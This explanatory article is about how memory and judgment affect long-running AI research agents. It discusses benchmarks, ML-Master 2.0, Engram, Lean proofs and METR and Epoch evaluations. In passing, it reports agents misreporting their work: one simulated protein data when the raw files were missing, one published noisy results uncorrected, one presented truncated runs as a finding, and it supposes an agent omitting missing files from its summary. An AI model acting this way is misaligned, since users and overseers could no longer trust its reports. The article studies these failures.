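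At its highest setting, GPT-6 Astra passed 39 of 168 runs across 56 tasks. All of these passes were on the same 17 tasks, where it passed 76% of its runs. If every run had the same 23.2% chance of passing, it would have passed at least one run on about 31 tasks. Opus 5.5's 46 passes were also concentrated, falling on 25 tasks.

An agent that forgets details at random should fail a task on some runs and complete it on others. Failing the same task every time suggests a cause that stays the same between runs, such as a gap in the agent's expertise, a habit of checking its work badly or an unreasonable requirement in the task. Repeated failure is therefore evidence against random forgetting as the main cause, but memory can also fail consistently, for example if every summary leaves out the same kind of instruction.

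### What would tell the causes apart

Most of the failures in these benchmarks have more than one plausible cause. A researcher could distinguish between them by giving the agent one missing piece and seeing whether the rest of its work improves:

| What happened | Ability it suggests | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 used a paper's starting values instead of the question's | Finding | Repeat the question's values just before the calculation |
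| Agents counted parts of the background as particles | Combining evidence, or domain knowledge | Supply correct outlines and see whether the agent then measures the particles correctly |
| GPT-6 Astra noticed noise in its results but published them uncorrected | Remembering, or judging | Put its own remark about the noise in front of it when it writes the paper |
| An agent simulated protein data after finding the raw files missing | Judging | Give a fresh agent only the file list and ask whether the analysis is possible |
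| Agents kept refining an implausible crystal structure | Judging, or domain knowledge | Show the structure to a fresh agent and ask whether it is plausible |
| GPT-6 Astra left out the decay of excited atoms as a source of error | Domain knowledge | Ask in a short prompt which sources of error matter |
| GLM 5.3 carried an early sign error through linked problems | Judging earlier work | Correct the sign and run the later problems again |

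In the crystal example, if a fresh agent recognised the problem immediately, then the model had the necessary knowledge and something about the long run must have kept it from using it. If the fresh agent also accepted the structure, better notes or a larger context window would probably not help.

For such a test to work, the reminder has to restate only what the agent once knew, such as "the last third of the results is noisy." A reminder to "smooth the results before publishing" would also make the decision for the agent. The researcher should also add an irrelevant note of the same length to some runs, because any interruption might prompt the agent to check its work.

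The tests would also need many runs. On the FrontierPhysics tasks that Opus 5.5 passed at least once, it passed 61% of its runs, so a single success after a reminder would be weak evidence that the reminder helped. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 61% to 80%, a researcher would need about 86 runs with the reminder and 86 without. Opus 5.5 cost about $23 per run on Terminal-Bench-Science. At that price, testing one type of failure would cost about $4,000.

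## Long research runs, with and without memory

To measure how much memory contributes to a long project, a researcher can run the same project with and without a memory system. Everything else should stay the same, including the model, the tools and the *compute*, the amount of computation the agent may use. Otherwise, an agent with notes and twice as many attempts might do better only because of the extra attempts. Developers published several long runs with memory in 2026, but their comparisons also changed things other than memory.

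### A day on each competition

MLE-bench, an OpenAI benchmark, consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate machine-learning model for a dataset. An agent earns a medal if its model would have ranked high enough among the human entries. In *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Agentic Science*, Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave an agent called ML-Master 2.0 up to 24 hours for each competition.

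The agent works in phases. It writes a plan with several directions to explore, tries them in parallel, and then writes the next plan. Its memory has three layers, modelled on the caches in a computer:

| Layer | What it holds | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Evolving experience | Code, error messages and scores from the current phase | Until the phase ends |
| Refined knowledge | A summary of each finished phase, with the main findings and the reasons for decisions | Until the competition ends |
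| Prior wisdom | General strategies from earlier competitions, such as settings that usually work | Permanently |

The full text of every plan, and of the work that led to the first running program, also stays in the top layer throughout.

Findings move between the layers at three points. When the agent finishes every direction in a plan, it summarizes the phase and drops the raw record from its context. When the competition ends, it extracts general lessons and files them under a short description of the task. Before writing any code for a new competition, it uses embedding search to find the old tasks with the most similar descriptions and reads their lessons.

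In the enzyme project, this agent would see the readings from the six suspicious runs while it cleaned the data. Once it moved on to fitting curves, it would know about them only from its summary of the cleaning phase. As with ordinary compaction, the summary could leave out the reason for discarding the runs. But the agent would write it after completing a piece of work, when it knows how the piece turned out, rather than whenever the context window fills up.

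ML-Master 2.0 won nearly twice as many medals as its predecessor:

| Difficulty of competition | ML-Master | ML-Master 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 48.5% | 75.8% |
| Medium | 20.2% | 50.9% |
| High | 24.4% | 42.2% |
| All | 29.3% | 56.4% |

The percentages are consistent with three attempts at each competition, which would mean the new version won 127 medals in 225 attempts and the original ML-Master won 66. Chance can't explain a gap that large, but memory is only one possible explanation. The original used a fixed search rule to choose its next experiment, whereas the new version makes its own plans. The new version also starts with lessons from other competitions, which is more like having extra experience than keeping better track of the current project.

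The compute was probably not equal either. *ML-Master* (2025), the paper that introduced the earlier agent, reports the same 29.3% from runs of only 12 hours. If two attempts were independent, an agent with a 29% chance of a medal on each would win at least one medal 50% of the time. Real attempts tend to fail on the same competitions, so doubling the time would help less than that, but it could account for part of the gain. Even two agents given the same 24 hours may use very different numbers of tokens, especially if one runs experiments in parallel.

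### Passing a project from agent to agent

Engram, a system from MIT described in *Enabling Long-Horizon Systems Research* (2026), gives a project to a series of agents, one after another. Each agent forms a hypothesis, writes code and tests it in a simulator. When it has finished, or has used up the useful part of its context window, it saves its code, scores and logs in an *archive*. It also writes a *research digest* of what it tried, what failed and why, and what to try next. The next agent starts with an empty context window, reads the digest, and fetches only what it needs from the archive.

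The main test was to copy a large dataset from one cloud data centre to many others as cheaply as possible within a time limit. The data could pass through intermediate sites to avoid expensive links. Human experts wrote the problem as a *mixed-integer linear program*, a set of equations and inequalities in which some of the variables must be whole numbers, and simplified it until a computer could solve it. This worked better than the obvious approach of looking for the cheapest branching route, or Steiner tree. Copying the data with the experts' design cost $626.

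In one run, Engram moved from the obvious approach to the better one, but only after things had got worse:

| Stage | Approach | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Steiner tree | $772 |
| Next agent | Linear program | $1,104 |
| Follow-up attempt | Failed, and the agent reported "no opportunities" | – |
| Later agent | Smaller linear program, with settings to keep it solvable | $644 |

A search that keeps only the best-scoring programs would have dropped the linear program at $1,104. The digest recorded why an agent had tried it, so a later agent could work out what had gone wrong. The reason for discarding the six enzyme runs is the same kind of information.

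But the agent that saw no opportunities had also inherited a digest. A good record made the recovery possible but did not guarantee it, and the run would have looked like a failure if it had ended one agent earlier.

The researchers compared Engram with Glia, their own earlier system, in which a single agent works until its context window is full. They also tested three evolutionary systems, which repeatedly change a program and keep the versions that score well. In those systems, the language model sees code and scores but not the reasoning behind earlier attempts. Over ten runs, Engram had the lowest average cost of the five:

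| Method | Cost |
|---|---|
| Engram with GPT-5.2, a stronger model | $622 |
| Human experts | $626 |
| Engram | $662 |
| Glia | $706 |
| FunSearch (evolutionary) | $719 |
| OpenEvolve (evolutionary) | $728 |
| EoH (evolutionary) | $782 |

Glia is the most useful comparison because its agent works much like each of Engram's. Passing the project between agents lowered the average cost by $44, and switching to GPT-5.2 lowered it by another $40, so the better model helped about as much as the better memory. With GPT-5.2, Engram also found a method the experts hadn't used, based on dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by combining solutions to smaller ones.

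The methods were given equal numbers of simulations. This is a sensible way to match compute if simulations use most of it, but agents can differ greatly in how much they reason between simulations. Engram's cost had already fallen to around $700 after ten simulations, below the level where Glia stopped improving. A single agent could probably run ten simulations before its context window filled up, so some of Engram's advantage may have little to do with full context windows. Giving each agent in the same succession only the best program so far, without the digest, would show how much the recorded reasons contribute.

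The digest seems to have mattered less on six other problems in computer systems design. Engram and OpenEvolve scored within 1% of each other on three of them, and Engram did 6% to 28% better on the other three. Small changes may be enough to reach a good solution to some of these problems, in which case an agent loses little by forgetting why earlier attempts failed.

### Notes in a card game

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that keeping notes in files helped the model three times as much as it helped Claude Opus 4.8 at Slay the Spire. In this computer game, the player builds a deck of cards while fighting through several acts, and starts again with a basic deck after losing. The model could note which cards work well together or how a certain enemy attacks.

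The threefold difference is hard to interpret without the scores. Notes could have raised Opus 4.8's score by 2 points and Fable 5's by 6, or Opus 4.8's by 20 and Fable 5's by 60. Anthropic also reported that Fable 5 reached the final act three times as often, which could mean 3% of games instead of 1%, or 90% instead of 30%. In the announcement, Anthropic doesn't give the number of games or say whether the two models used similar amounts of compute.

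Fable 5 may have written better notes or used them better. It may also have got further in each game and so had more to write about. Having each model play with the other's notes could separate these explanations.

The result fits the earlier finding that the value of a memory depends on the model using it, since notes made some models worse at visual puzzles. But the result is weak evidence about today's best models. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that by October the leading models were winning more than 90% of games at the basic difficulty, after struggling to win any six months before.

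### Proofs that nobody has to reread

A long run can avoid much of the memory problem if a program checks the work during the run. During testing, Claude Fable 5.2 formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Mathematicians had known a proof since the 1990s, and formalising it meant writing it in such detail that a computer could check every step.

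An agent can write a formal proof much longer than its context window because it doesn't need to see most of it. A small example in Lean, a language for formal proofs, shows why. This code states that the sum of two even numbers is even, and then uses that fact to prove the same for three:

```
theorem two_evens (a b : Nat) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) :
    Even (a + b) := by
  -- a proof of any length goes here

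theorem three_evens (a b c : Nat)
    (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) (hc : Even c) :
    Even (a + b + c) :=
  two_evens (a + b) c (two_evens a b ha hb) hc
```

The last line applies the first theorem twice, once to a and b, and once to their sum and c. The agent needs only the statement of `two_evens` to write this line, namely that a + b is even if a and b are even. The length of the proof doesn't matter, and the agent could have written it weeks earlier in a context window that no longer exists. Because Lean has checked the proof, the agent can rely on the result without rereading or remembering the proof.

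Lean also checks each use of `two_evens`. If the agent applied it to a number that it had not shown to be even, Lean would reject the step. If the agent later added a missing condition to `two_evens`, Lean would report an error in `three_evens` and in every other theorem that used the old version. Lean therefore finds the dependent results even if the agent has forgotten them, whereas the agent in the enzyme project has to remember which results depend on the Celsius assumption.

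A proof checker changes the effect of errors in a long run because it detects almost every invalid step. In the earlier arithmetic, success depended heavily on how many errors an agent could detect and repair. An agent may still forget which approaches failed and retry one, but this wastes time without making the final result wrong.

If the agent mistranslates a definition, Lean may accept a valid proof of a different theorem, because a checker can't determine which theorem was intended. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is short enough for mathematicians to inspect for such errors. Fable 5.2 started from a proof mathematicians had already found, so the run isn't evidence that it could have planned such a proof by itself.

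### Why a laboratory seldom has such a checker

Software has weaker checkers. A compiler catches certain kinds of error, and tests catch others if someone has written them. Together they let an agent change a very large program without keeping all of it in context. The payments company Stripe told Anthropic that Fable 5 made a change throughout a 50-million-line program in a day, and that a team would have needed more than two months to do it by hand.

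Laboratory analysis depends on facts about the world that no program can derive from the files. A program can prove that it converted a temperature correctly from Fahrenheit to Celsius, but not that the thermometer recorded Fahrenheit or that the six runs belonged in the analysis. Judging whether a result is good enough to support a conclusion also requires standards that scientists rarely write down in full.

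Some parts of the work can be made checkable, though. Suppose the agent in the enzyme project could exclude the suspicious runs in either of these ways:

```
exclude run_07, run_12, run_19, run_23, run_31, run_40

exclude every run with high activity above 60 °C
```

The list and the rule both remove the same six runs at first. When the agent converts the ten mislabelled files and reruns its analysis from the beginning, the list still excludes those runs, but the rule readmits them because their corrected temperatures are no longer above 60 degrees. The agent needn't remember that it excluded them, because the reason for the exclusion is in the code and is applied again on each run.

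A laboratory can also measure a reference sample in every run. If an enzyme known to fail at 50 °C seems to fail at 122 degrees in ten of the files, those files are clearly in Fahrenheit, since 50 °C is 122 °F. But scientists have to plan for this before they take the measurements, and each reference sample reveals only certain kinds of mistake.

The best evidence for memory in long runs comes from tasks where results are easy to check. Engram's agents could test an idea from the digest in a simulator, and ML-Master 2.0 could measure whether a change improved its model. Zhu and colleagues chose machine learning partly because feedback is cheap and immediate, whereas a chemistry experiment may take months. A wrong note about an enzyme might stay in an agent's memory for the whole project if testing it required more lab work.

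### A week of genomics

Agents have nevertheless completed long projects in laboratory science. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 spent more than a week on a genomics project with only high-level guidance from people. It assembled measurements from millions of cells in 138 animal species, then designed and trained a model to recognise cells that do the same job in distantly related animals. This model outperformed one recently published in the journal *Science*, despite being a hundred times smaller.

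This is strong evidence that an agent can complete such a project. One verified success refutes the claim that no agent can work on a scientific problem for a week. It can't show how often agents succeed, because companies choose which successes to announce. If an agent has a 10% chance of completing a project, a company that tries twenty projects has an 88% chance of at least one success. It also doesn't show whether the agent remembered its earlier decisions well or repeatedly reconstructed them from its files.

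On the day of Anthropic's announcement, METR (2026) concluded that Mythos 5 was probably unable to "fully and reliably" automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The two reports are compatible because Anthropic described one project that worked, while METR judged whether the model could reliably finish such projects.

METR tested the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no publicly available model had solved before, but it misread subtle instructions on some of the difficult ones. In a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to use and which information to prioritise. Such poor judgment could damage a long project even if the agent forgot nothing, because an agent also relies on its judgment to decide what to write in its notes.

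### Work for a research institute

Researchers have to choose the tasks in advance to count failures as well as successes. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) did this by giving six models eleven tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, including planning research, running pilot experiments and designing graphics. They graded the results by the standard they would apply to an employee.

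The best models in October, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, met 65% of the requirements on average, but a person would still have had to revise or reject every piece of work. If a task had ten requirements and a model met each one independently 65% of the time, it would meet all ten in only 1% of attempts. To meet all ten half of the time, it would have to meet each one 93% of the time.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested these two newer models and four others, and again none met the employee standard. This is a little less surprising because the test drops tasks that models have mastered, so it will keep producing failures even as models improve. By October, Epoch had removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt.

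In one of the October failures, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other language models. It set their token limit too low, and 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about what those models could do.

The agent had chosen the limit itself, so the information it needed was in its own experiment. It may have lost track of the setting, or known it without seeing what it implied. The equivalent task in SciValidityBench would be working out why a value is missing. A note recording only the limit might not have helped. It would probably have helped to note that an empty answer may mean the model ran out of tokens, but an agent able to write that would already have understood the problem.

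A program could have done part of this checking by labeling each run as correct, wrong or cut off, and excluding the cut-off runs from the success rate. The agent would then have had to explain the 22% before it could report a result.

### Better at checkable work than at judgment

Evaluations of the newest models show the same gap between work that a program can check and work that requires judgment. METR (2026) found Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with verifiable results. But METR thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, though it was uncertain about this.

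METR based the first of these conclusions mainly on one task, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, along with information from Anthropic. The task is a restricted version of a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. An agent gets a clear measurement after each attempt, so it can discover that an idea recommended in its notes doesn't work. For the previous model, Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had also used a task called Sunlight, in which the agent carries out open-ended research and writes a report. A single number can't show whether such a report addresses a good question or relies on the right evidence.

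Anthropic supplied some of the evidence for the Mythos 5.2 evaluation and could edit METR's summary, although METR approved the final text. The evaluation dates from September, before METR completed a longer study of AI research inside Anthropic.

METR's general update that November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), looked at several kinds of work that depend on judgment. Models designed new tests of AI systems, but METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An argument can usually fit in a small part of a context window, so forgetting is an unlikely explanation for that result, and more memory probably wouldn't fix it.

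Weak judgment can still make an agent's memory worse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's account of exercises in which teams of experts worked with Mythos 5.2. The model helped greatly with literature review and data analysis, and 27 of the 32 participants thought they could not have finished in the 16 hours available without it. But Anthropic also found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". The model cited papers that were only superficially relevant, overestimated the novelty of a small variation on existing work, and was poor at judging which technical details mattered most.

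Every memory system that summarises has to judge repeatedly what is important enough to keep. ML-Master 2.0 does this at the end of each phase, and each of Engram's agents does it when writing the digest. If the enzyme agent wrongly judges that the exact shape of a curve is important and the reason for excluding six runs is not, its summaries will consistently keep the shape and omit the reason.

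### Obstacles left out of the report

A digest also depends on agents reporting what they failed to do. In a short task, the user might notice if the agent didn't mention an obstacle, such as a missing file, but in a long one the next reader may be another agent with an empty context window. Suppose two of the 48 enzyme files are missing, and the agent analyses the other 46 and writes "analysed the temperature data". Even if the memory system stores and retrieves this note perfectly, an agent that reads it will assume that the analysis is complete. It may then compare the results with those from a full set of files, or conclude that the missing runs showed nothing unusual.

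A harness could track obstacles without relying on the agent's account. Every tool call passes through it, so it can keep its own list of files that failed to open and programs that stopped with an error, and put any unresolved ones at the top of the next agent's notes. This wouldn't catch an obstacle that produces no error message, such as ten files that open normally but have their temperatures in the wrong unit.
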